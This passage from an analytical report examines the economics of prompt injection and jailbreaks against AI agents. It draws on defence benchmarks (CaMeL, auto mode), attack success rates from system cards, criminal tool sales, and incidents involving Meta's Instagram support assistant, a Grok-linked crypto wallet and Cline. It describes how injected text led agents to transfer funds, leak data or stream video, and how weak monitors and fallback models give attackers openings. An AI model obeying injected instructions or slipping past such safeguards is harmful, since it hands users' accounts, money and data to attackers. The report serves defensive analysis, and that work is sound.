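| CaMeL | roughly 8 to 15 times |

*AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens on AgentDojo, compared with 2.60 million for Progent and 2.37 million for DRIFT. CaMeL's additional task failures probably cost more than its tokens. With Gemini, it used about 127,000 input tokens per task, which would cost about 25 cents at $2 per million. An employee who spends 15 minutes on a failed task costs $12.50 at $50 an hour. If a company runs 1,000 tasks a day, a drop of 13.4 percentage points in the success rate means 134 more failures and about 34 hours of extra work each day.

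Some of these figures may understate CaMeL's performance, because *AttriGuard*, *AgentSys* and the Argus paper all propose rival defences, and their researchers had little reason to make CaMeL work well. Peters-Gill and colleagues had the opposite incentive because they want to extend CaMeL, but they measured almost the same loss of completed tasks as the Argus paper.

How much protection a company gets for this price depends on the model and the kind of agent. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' security test of 949 attacked tasks per model, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the defence made no measurable difference to its security. The researchers warn that the test used a fixed set of attacks, and that adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model.

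CaMeL did worse in the Argus paper, where it stopped only 54.8% of attacks, compared with 2.7% without any defence. In *INFUSE*, a simplified version of CaMeL for command-line agents did not clearly reduce successful attacks. A plan that limits an agent to certain tools may offer little protection when one of those tools can run almost any command.

The guarantee also fails when agents delegate work to one another, even if CaMeL protects each of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data, after which no attack in their test succeeded. The fix reduced task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

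### Claude Opus 5 in the browser

The best published result for a browser agent comes from combining cheaper defences. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's safety tests, describes 129 browser scenarios containing attacks by professional red-teamers. The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario. Without added safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 11 scenarios (8.5%). With a set of safeguards called auto mode, no attempt succeeded.

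Auto mode has two layers of defense. Probes flag tool results that appear to contain an attack, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions. An attack has to get past both layers. Anthropic designed them to fail independently, though a very unusual attack might still get past both.

The defense layers mattered more than the choice of model. Without them, attackers succeeded in 81 scenarios against the older Claude Opus 4.8 and in 71 against Claude Mythos 5. With auto mode, they succeeded in one scenario against Opus 4.8 and none against Mythos 5. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, credits the model, but the article explains that the result of zero successful attacks depends on auto mode.

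Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, and an attacker who studied auto mode for weeks would have more than ten attempts. Anthropic's results show that auto mode helps, but they do not show how much delay it adds or how often it blocks honest work.

Protection was less complete for other kinds of work. Anthropic tested the probes without the second layer in coding tasks, where they reduced the success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 4 of 40 scenarios, down from 13 without the probes. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded in one of 14 scenarios with or without the probes.

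## Do more capable models make prose attacks more expensive?

The best-protected models of 2026 are much more expensive to attack than the leading models of 2024, but greater capability seems to explain only a small part of the change. A model's robustness depends mostly on how much work its developer puts into protecting it. Progress also helps attackers, because capable models can write attacks and capable agents have access to more worth stealing.

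### Hours of expert work per jailbreak

The clearest measurement of a rising cost is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI's experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would get help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. This took an expert 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for the later one. At $50 an hour, the labour cost rose from about $8 to at least $350. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

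Part of the increase arose because a weakness in the first model was already public. The expert only had to find and apply it, so someone else had already done most of the work counted in the fixed cost F. The other model required a new jailbreak. If that jailbreak became public before the developer fixed it, the next attacker might again need only minutes. The 40-fold difference therefore applies to the first attacker to find a working jailbreak.

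The comparison also covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended kinds of request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that jailbreaks for other kinds of request were often much easier to find, even on the same model, and that basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent models. Open-weight models were even harder to protect, because users can remove the safeguards. But where defences were strong, AISI expected that a novice would need far longer than its expert to develop a jailbreak like the seven-hour one.

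By late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. That streak seems to have ended in June 2026, when AISI and other testers found none in Claude Fable 5 before its launch. Bounty hunters also spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding one, which implies an average of at least 330 hours per universal jailbreak. That would be another increase of more than 40-fold, though the estimate is only loosely comparable with the earlier one because the testers differed in skill and the tests did not cover the same requests.

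### Prompt injection results by date

Anthropic's system cards report attack success rates for several successive models, which allows a comparison over time. The three main tests are Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, a coding test and a computer use test. The benchmark replays attacks that succeeded in Gray Swan's public contests. The other two tests are adaptive, and in their latest versions an automated Gray Swan attacker called Shade makes 200 attempts at each scenario.

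The table shows results without safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection. The benchmark column gives the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and the other two columns give the share of single attempts that succeeded. The February figures come from VentureBeat, and the June figures come from a company blog's discussion of the Fable 5 system card (Digital Applied, 2026). The July figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the September figures come from its card for Claude Fable 5.1.

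| Published in 2026 | Model | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Coding, per attempt | Computer use, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0% | 17.8% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 2.09% | – |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.41% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – | – |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 2.50% |
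| September | Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 0.18% |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 0.30% | 2.25% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 0.07% |
| September | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | – | – |

The largest improvement was in computer use, where the attack success rate fell from 17.8% against Opus 4.6 to 0.07% (two successes in 2,800 attempts) against Fable 5.1. If the cost per attempt stayed the same, the cost per success rose to about 250 times its earlier level in seven months.

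In coding, the published success rate of attacks rose from zero in 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 to more than 9% on Fable 5.1. Much of this rise comes from changes in the tests, but newer models have not always been more robust. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, then its newest and most capable model, had scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which did better than Opus 4.8 in coding, so Mythos 5 was probably less robust in coding than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April.

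### The same model with different scores

Opus 5 appears twice in the table. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate against it after 15 attempts more than doubled, from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. Between those two results, the benchmark that Anthropic reports gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, for a total of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, so more than a third of the attacks in the September result were new.

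The changes in the coding test were larger. Fable 5's rate rose from 0.41% in June to 9.70% in September, mainly because Anthropic changed what it was measuring: the September tests were the first to include Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 for risky requests. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1, so both scores mostly measure Opus 4.8.

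The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 also rose, from 2.09% in June to 9.77% when it stood in for Fable 5.1 in September. That may be because the requests that trigger a fallback are unusually dangerous, or because Gray Swan changed the attacker or the scenarios.

Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, compared with 2.68% for the older version. Its success rate was 86.87% against Fable 5, 56.87% against Fable 5.1 and 19.47% against Sonnet 5, with extended thinking on. It broke at least 36 of the 40 scenarios on every model. Anthropic's probes reduced the rate against Opus 5 to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

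The ranking also changed, with Opus 5 more robust than Fable 5 against the older attacker but slightly less robust against the stronger one. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will resist a better attacker, even on the same 40 scenarios.

Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a realistic threat, because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios used in the test. A real attacker rarely knows exactly what the target agent is doing, and each failed attempt increases the risk of detection. But anyone can buy access to a commercial coding agent and practise on it, so some real attackers could get part of this advantage.

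Training a better attacker also costs money, so in the cost formula Gray Swan increased F to get a higher p. Suppose the extra training cost $100,000 and each attempt costs five cents. The attempts needed for one success against Opus 5 would then cost less than six cents instead of about $1.87, a saving of $1.81. The attacker would need about 55,000 successes to recover the training cost. The investment makes more sense for someone who can make only a few attempts before being noticed and so needs an attack that works almost every time.

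### How much do extra attempts help?

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 - (1 - p)^k, assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The system cards report success rates after one attempt and after many, so we can test that assumption. In the table, the measured result for the adaptive tests is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
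|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, benchmark, July | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, benchmark, September | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.30% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |
| Fable 5, computer use | 2.50% | 200 | 99.4% | 42.9% |
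| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 200 | 13% | 14.3% |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 10 | 23.5% | 9.1% |

In eight of the nine rows, attackers succeeded less often than the formula predicts. Rounding could explain part of the small gaps on the benchmark. Opus 5's 0.2% in July, for instance, could be as low as 0.15%, which would imply 2.2% after 15 attempts, close to the measured 2.0%. But rounding cannot explain the gaps in the coding and computer-use tests. If each attempt against Opus 5 in coding had an independent 2.68% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have beaten essentially all 40 scenarios, but attackers beat only 27.

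The successes were concentrated in some scenarios. In computer use, all five successful attempts against Opus 5 were in one of the 14 scenarios. An attacker who wanted that action would have needed about 40 attempts on average, while one who wanted any of the other 13 would have failed in all 200 attempts. Opus 4.6's 78.6% matches 11 scenarios out of 14, so it probably withstood all 200 attempts in the other three.

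Fable 5.1 in computer use is the exception, but only two attempts succeeded. They were in different scenarios, as would usually happen if successes were spread at random. Two successes are too few to show whether its remaining weaknesses are concentrated.

Extra attempts therefore help less than the formula suggests when an attacker needs a particular action from a particular agent. If the first 50 attempts fail, the target is more likely to be resistant, and the attacker may do better to try the next 50 on a different target. But even after 200 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so an attacker with thousands of attempts might get through.

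Concentration matters less to an attacker who targets many people at once. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that falls for it. With an average success rate of 0.1%, a thousand attempts produce one success on average, whether the weakness is spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of task. Concentration only changes how much the results vary between campaigns. If most emails fail everywhere and a few work often, most campaigns will achieve nothing and an occasional one will succeed many times.

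The measured figures may also understate what a patient attacker could do. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the latest ones, so Shade does not learn from its failures on the latest models. A person who revises the attack after each failure could have a better chance on the two-hundredth attempt than on the first.

### Is capability the cause?

There is only weak evidence that more capable models resist manipulation better, even though they should be better at working out what their users want and noticing text that doesn't fit. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on the science test GPQA with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 agent challenge, capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The correlation in the 2026 contest was about as weak.

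Running the same model with and without extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before it acts, is a cleaner test than comparing models that were also trained differently. More reasoning often helps, but a good enough attack can still succeed. In computer use, thinking reduced the attack success rate from 3.57% to 0.18% against Opus 5 and from 4.86% to 2.25% against Sonnet 5. In coding, the stronger attacker succeeded about half as often against Sonnet 5 when the model could think, but slightly more often against Opus 5 (90.93%, compared with 84.94% without thinking).

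These comparisons were not possible for the Claude 5 models before September. Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had found an error in the earlier tests, where runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed thinking. The earlier figures therefore can't be used to measure the effect of reasoning, because both sets of runs included it.

The differences among Anthropic's own models are also hard to explain mainly by capability. Anthropic considered Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, yet attacks succeeded less often against Opus 5 on the benchmark, in computer use and in the browser. Sonnet 5, which belongs to a smaller and cheaper line of models, was the most robust of the four in both coding tests and in the browser without safeguards. In that browser test, 0.28% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 5 and 6.04% against Fable 5.

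### Differences between developers

On the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Fable 5.1. The best result for another developer was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the other models were between 24% and 53%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as vulnerable as Opus 5. Differences this large are hard to attribute to capability when all these models come from leading developers. Flash models are the fast, inexpensive part of Google's range, so greater capability is unlikely to explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash did better than most of the others.

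The UK AI Security Institute similarly attributed the strength of safeguards against jailbreaks mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into building, testing and deploying them. Some developers had also used their most advanced safeguards only in certain products, so the same company could sell both well-protected and poorly protected systems.

Anthropic publishes these comparisons and benefits from them, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and part of the set-up should have favoured Anthropic's competitors. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards against prompt injection, but reached the other companies' models through public services that may have had them. However, Gray Swan built the benchmark in partnership with model developers, which could have helped Anthropic, because a developer that knows what contest attacks look like can train its models to resist them.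 Such training would help against similar attacks but might not help against new kinds.

Contest entrants also tailor their attacks to the models in the contest, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that were not in it. To make the comparison fairer, Anthropic now reports results only for models that entrants did not attack, but this means that every model in the comparison is tested with attacks written for other models.

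### Old attacks and new models

Some of the improvement over time may therefore come from testing new models with attacks developed against old ones. The browser test shows how large this effect can be. Professional red-teamers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used them on newer models. In the Fable 5.1 test, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, across 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. But Fable 5.1 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 20 of the 29 successes.

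The attacks, written for Opus 4.7, succeeded about 17% of the time against its nearest relative, Opus 4.8, and about 0.9% of the time when Fable 5.1 itself answered. Some of the difference may be due to Fable 5.1's better training, and some is probably because nobody had practised on it. Separating the two effects would require red-teamers to spend as long on Fable 5.1 as they had spent on Opus 4.7.

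The same problem affects the benchmark on which Mythos Preview first stood out. Gray Swan and AISI developed it from attacks in the 2025 challenge, which were about a year old by the time of Anthropic's April results. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of those results, gives a single-attempt success rate of 0.1% against Mythos Preview, compared with about 18% against Opus 4.6. The rate for Mythos Preview was still near zero after 100 attempts. It resisted these attacks much better than Opus 4.6 did, but attackers had had a year to develop others.

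The age of the attacks cannot explain all of the progress. The 2025 attacks also predated Opus 4.6, yet they still worked on it. The older Shade had likewise trained on earlier Claude models, but its success rate in computer use differed more than tenfold between Fable 5 and Opus 5, which Anthropic released less than two months apart. Changes in training are the most plausible explanation for such differences. The size of the improvement is less certain, because attacks tend to succeed more often when someone puts more effort into building them.

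### When capability makes a system easier to attack

Making a model more capable can make the system around it less secure. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a capable model may be able to interpret a conversation that a weaker monitoring model can't, so the monitor fails to detect what the model is being asked to do. Developers have a reason to keep monitors small, because monitors run on every conversation. If the main model improves and the monitor doesn't, an attacker has more ways to get requests past the monitor.

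Fallback creates a different weakness. Because Fable 5.1 is so good at hacking, Anthropic sends some of its work to Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to manipulate. In the test with the stronger attacker, no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests. If 56.87% of all attempts succeeded, the attacker succeeded in about 89% of the attempts that reached Opus 4.8.

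This does not make Fable 5.1 immune. The classifier sends the requests that look most like hacking to Opus 4.8, and those probably contain the most damaging instructions, so the attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have been weaker. On Gray Swan's benchmark, where only 23% of attempts triggered a fallback, attacks succeeded at about the same rate against the fallback model (0.06%) and Fable 5.1 (0.07%).

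How much the weakness matters depends on what the model is used for. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average when Fable 5 launched. A company answering customers' questions would rarely encounter the older model, but one working on security-related code might encounter it most of the time. Anthropic has acknowledged the problem and is working on how its classifiers interact.

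### What attackers gain from better models

Most of the cost of a prose attack is the labour of writing and testing it, and language models can do both. GPT-5.4 wrote hundreds of new attacks from the LLMail-Inject data, and OpenAI trained a model to attack its own browser agent. Shade combines automated search with insights from human attackers. In the coding test, it made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 attempts per model. A person spending one minute on each attempt would need about 133 hours, which would cost about $6,700 at $50 an hour. Automated attempts at five cents each would cost $400.

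Developers can train models to refuse to write attacks, but that protection is temporary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) observes that the cost of building a model with a given level of capability has historically fallen quickly. As a result, dangerous abilities now limited to a few companies' models become harder to keep behind safeguards. AISI sees the delay that safeguards provide as useful because it gives defenders time to prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available.

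Developers can use the same tools and can start before a model's release. If attackers and developers both automate, the result may depend on how many separate weaknesses the system has, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws.

Better models also make a successful jailbreak more valuable. Anthropic tests how well versions of its models with reduced safety training can run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media, which gives an idea of what a complete jailbreak would unlock. Out of 32 points, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 on a campaign to discourage people from voting and 28.5 on one to inflame social divisions, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. The fully trained models refused both tasks. The targets were simulated users, so the scores do not show whether such a campaign would persuade real people.

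A biology trial supports the same conclusion. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the trial, in which participants had 16 hours to complete a demanding task with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for results produced with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model was far from replacing an expert team. But if a jailbreak saves an attacker 15 days of expert work instead of 8.4, the attacker can justify spending almost twice as long looking for it.

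### A bigger reward for each success

Prompt injection becomes more valuable to attackers as people give agents more to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that people are increasingly building agents into critical infrastructure and trusting them with tasks such as transferring valuable assets. An attacker who takes over an agent gains whatever access its user has given it, and people give more access to agents that work well.

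Once an attacker has a working text, another attempt is worth making if V, the value of a success to the attacker, is greater than c / p, where c is the cost of the attempt and p is the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs one cent and succeeds 1% of the time, a success has to be worth more than $1. If better training reduces the success rate to 0.1%, a success has to be worth more than $10.

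That tenfold increase would protect an assistant whose mailbox is worth $5 to a criminal, but not if its owner had also connected it to a payment system that raised the value of a successful attack to $500. An attacker could expect to make 5 cents per attempt against the older model without payment access (a 1% chance of $5) and 50 cents against the newer model with it (a 0.1% chance of $500).

Success rates don't measure this difference in value. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios, so the 2.64% rate against Fable 5.1 overstates what an attacker would have gained. Even at a rate of 0.07%, an attacker could gain a lot if the agent had authority over a company's bank account.

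## If prose attacks are cheap, how much harm have they done?

Documented losses from prose attacks are small. In one well-documented theft, an attacker took cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 from an AI-controlled wallet and then returned most of it. In another incident, up to 20,225 people may have lost control of their Instagram accounts, although the company blames a conventional bug. Searches of the public web have found thousands of injected texts, but few that could do serious damage. Either most prose attacks are unprofitable, or much of the harm goes unseen.

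### What researchers have demonstrated

Researchers' demonstrations show what an attack could do, but not how often criminals carry one out. Schneier and colleagues describe an experiment in which a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to secretly stream video of a user who had only asked about upcoming meetings. In another, an email made an assistant copy the attack and the user's private data into new messages, which spread the attack to their recipients.

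Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in about ten days in July 2026. One of them, Manifold Security, found that any extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. This attack used code rather than prose, but it shows how much private data a single agent can reach. Another team poisoned an agent's memory. Later that month, researchers warned that one phishing link could have let an attacker hijack OpenAI's tool for building workplace agents (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*).

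Researchers can stop once they have shown that they can get in. A criminal still has to make money from the access.

### Injected text on the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers first looked for phrases that often appear in known attacks. Most matches were harmless, such as security articles that quoted an attack. Google's Gemini model then classified each text by its purpose and by whether it looked out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

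Many of the remaining texts came from website owners. Some were playing pranks, some wanted AI summaries to add useful context or promote their business, and some wanted to keep AI agents away. A few texts were attempts to steal data or delete files, but they were crude and mostly looked like experiments or pranks. Google found little sign of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

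Google found that malicious texts became 32% more common between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate they would triple in a year. But Google did not publish the number of malicious texts, so the increase could come from a few websites.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed 81% of these. Only 220 were in comments and other user posts, where an outsider can plant text on someone else's site.

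The researchers found about 3,300 more injections through two services that scan internet-connected machines. In the whole collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, and the most common one only asked for random numbers. When the researchers tested injections on 13 models that were summarising web pages, the models complied at most 8% of the time. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models could see the structure of the page.

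Both searches relied on known phrases, so they could have missed the most careful attackers. They also could not cover private email, where an attacker can choose the victim.

*Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, is more worrying. In December 2025 the team found a scam page for "military glasses" with hidden text meant to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Text on other pages was meant to trigger payments or leak sensitive information. Unit 42 concluded that criminals were using prompt injection, but it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad-review system. It rated severity by each attack's intended effect, because defenders can rarely see which attacks succeed.

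*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler also found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. The text is evidence of what the sites' owners want, but it isn't evidence that any agent paid.

Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated soon. More capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers are using their own agents to reduce costs.

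### Tools for sale

Criminals have begun selling tools for these attacks. *Notes from Underground*, published by the security company Proofpoint in July 2026, describes adverts on closed criminal forums for programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing prompt injections. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month, the price of three hours of labour at $50 an hour. Someone who buys a working tool avoids the fixed cost of finding an attack.

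It is unclear how well the tools work. Proofpoint considered them experimental and doubted that an agent would read the text in one of the sample PDFs. In November, Underhill noted in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using the techniques widely. Sophos, another security company, collected adverts for many kinds of criminal AI tools but had not verified the sellers' claims. An advert shows that a seller hopes to find buyers, and a buyer who made no money would have little reason to renew.

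### Three incidents with real victims

**Instagram accounts.** In March 2026 Meta let an AI support assistant help people who were locked out of their accounts. Attackers asked it to send password reset links to their own email addresses. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report that the breach began on April 17 and affected 20,225 people. Meta discovered it more than six weeks later, on May 31, the same day that instructions began to spread on Telegram.

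In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta counted users as victims if someone had reset their password through the tool, they had no second login step, and an outsider had probably entered their account. Some of them may have reset their own passwords, so the count is an upper limit. Meta did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had seen.

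The attackers' earnings are also uncertain. They claimed to have taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that hackers advertised stolen names for sale, and SecurityWeek relays reports of sales on the dark web. None of these reports establishes what buyers paid.

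Meta blames a bug in separate code that should have checked whether the email address belonged to the account. The attackers needed only ordinary language, so this was a prose attack, but a web form with the same bug would have been just as easy to abuse. The incident is therefore weak evidence that attackers can profit from manipulating models.

In May 2026 an attacker manipulated Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankr, an agent that handles cryptocurrency, into transferring three billion DRB tokens out of a wallet linked to Grok. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, no one at xAI administered the wallet, which was controlled through Grok's account on X.

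CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts the loss at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, based on posts and transaction details. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a similar range. The number of tokens is more certain than their value, because selling three billion at once could have lowered the price. Bankr's developer said the attacker had returned 80%. The disputed remainder was worth about $30,000 to $40,000, slightly more than Google's top bounty for an AI flaw.

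**Cline's software package.** Cline, which makes a coding agent, used an AI system to sort problem reports from the public. The system could run commands, so a prompt injection in a report could start an attack on the company's publishing credentials. A researcher warned Cline on January 1, 2026, but the company did not act until he published the flaw on February 9. It then removed the vulnerable system within 30 minutes but, as Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) admits, failed to cancel one stolen credential.

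On February 17 someone used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without the user's consent. The altered version remained available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, since one person or automated system can download a program several times.

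Cline compared the altered version with the previous one and checked every release from the eight weeks when the flaw existed. It found no malicious code and no theft of user data, so the main measurable harm was the work of the cleanup and audit. The attacker also needed conventional hacking skills to get from the injection to the credential.

### Why an attacker may not bother

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, studied a similar puzzle: most internet users neglect security precautions but escape regular harm. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), he points out that two billion users cannot each face a determined attacker, since even two million criminals would each have to divide their attention among 1,000 users.

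A criminal who wants money will keep attacking only if attacks are profitable on average. Herley counts finding suitable victims and turning access into money among the costs, so a technically easy attack can still lose money.

Finding victims is hard when few people are worth attacking. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay. To pick targets that well, the attacker needs a clue that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among other people. Someone attacking agents faces the same problem, because outsiders usually can't see which agent reads a person's email or what it is allowed to do.

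Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) adds that an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs targets whose value is unusually high and visible. Unlike most mailboxes, short Instagram names fit this description well, because they are scarce and anyone can see them.

Access can also be hard to profit from. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who accept the stolen money and forward it in a way banks can't undo. Each mule is useful only once or twice, and Herley argues that the shortage of mules limits theft more than the shortage of stolen passwords does. Criminals once paid about $100 to $180 to have their software installed on a thousand computers in rich countries. At those prices, 4,000 installations like those in the Cline incident would have earned $400 to $720. Developers' computers may be worth much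 more, but only to someone who can use what is on them.

A prose attack also has to pay better than the fraud a criminal already commits. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because targeting people still works. This is speculative, but it would explain why criminals are testing tools without using them widely.

These arguments apply only to attackers who want money. A spy who reads a minister's email does not need to sell it, and the people who defaced the Obama White House's Instagram account with pro-Iranian messages got what they wanted as soon as they gained access.

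### When agents can spend money

Agents weaken several of Herley's constraints. An attacker can send the same text to everyone without knowing who has a useful agent. The condition V > c / p, which compares the value of a success with the cost of getting one, then needs two more terms. Let d be the share of recipients whose agents have valuable access, and m the cost of turning a success into money. With p now the chance of success against such an agent, a message pays on average if

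d p (V - m) > c.

Suppose a message costs one cent, the attack works on 1% of recipients who have a suitable agent, and collecting the money from each success costs $100 in labour. To make a profit, the attacker needs an average success to bring in more than $1,100 if one recipient in 1,000 has a suitable agent, but only more than $110 if one in ten does. Prose attacks could therefore become profitable as more people use agents, even if the agents become no easier to manipulate.

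AI can also reduce m. Herley considered any attack that needs work on each victim hard to scale, but an attacker's own agents could search thousands of stolen mailboxes for passwords or unpaid invoices. The operator who attacked print-management software in August 2026 needed only a few hundred agents to break into 395 organisations.

Attacking an agent with a wallet can almost eliminate the problem of collecting the money. In the Grok case, the payment happened as soon as the manipulation succeeded, so the attacker needed no mule. No bank could reverse the transfer, so recovery depended on negotiation. Agents that pay through banks or cards are less attractive targets because the victim can often dispute the payment. Private data falls in between, since an attacker can copy it at once but still has to find a buyer or blackmail the owner.

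Mass attacks still have disadvantages. Herley notes that they are easy to see and attract competitors as well as defenders. A million copies of the same email also give developers many examples for training a filter. Herley's argument therefore still explains why most possible attacks never happen, but it is less reassuring to someone whose agent can make irreversible payments.

### How much harm goes unseen?

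A victim may not notice that an agent has been hijacked, especially if the agent's reply shows no sign of the attack, as the rules of the indirect injection contest required. A company that does notice something wrong may blame a stolen password or an employee's mistake. It may also have no duty to tell anyone. Meta's figures are public because it notified state authorities that personal data may have been exposed, but a company whose agent sent a confidential price list to a competitor would often have no duty to notify them.

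All three incidents left public traces, on Instagram profiles, a blockchain and a software registry, as one would expect if outsiders mostly learn about attacks they can see for themselves. Meta took six weeks to discover its breach, which shows that a large company can miss thousands of suspicious actions by its own system.

But security companies have good reasons to publicise successful attacks. Unit 42, Proofpoint and Zscaler sell protection or belong to companies that do, and they search for attacks across large amounts of traffic. If criminals were regularly stealing money through agents, these companies would probably have found more victims by now, so low payoffs are the better explanation for the lack of reported thefts of money. The lack of reports is weaker evidence about stolen data, because the owner still has the original and may never learn that a copy exists. Data theft could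 therefore be much more common than reported.

Better data could separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If few attacks pay | If much harm goes unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy agents with fake mailboxes and wallets | Serious attacks rarely arrive | Serious attacks arrive often |
| Reviews of what real agents did in the past | Few undiscovered hijackings | Many undiscovered hijackings |
| A new legal duty to report hijackings | Little change in the number of cases | A sudden jump without a similar jump in attacks on decoys |
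| Sales records from criminal forums | Few customers renew | Many customers renew |

When agents can make payments, attacks on them are more profitable, but victims are also more likely to notice because money goes missing. An increase in reported theft after agents gain this ability would therefore not settle the question.

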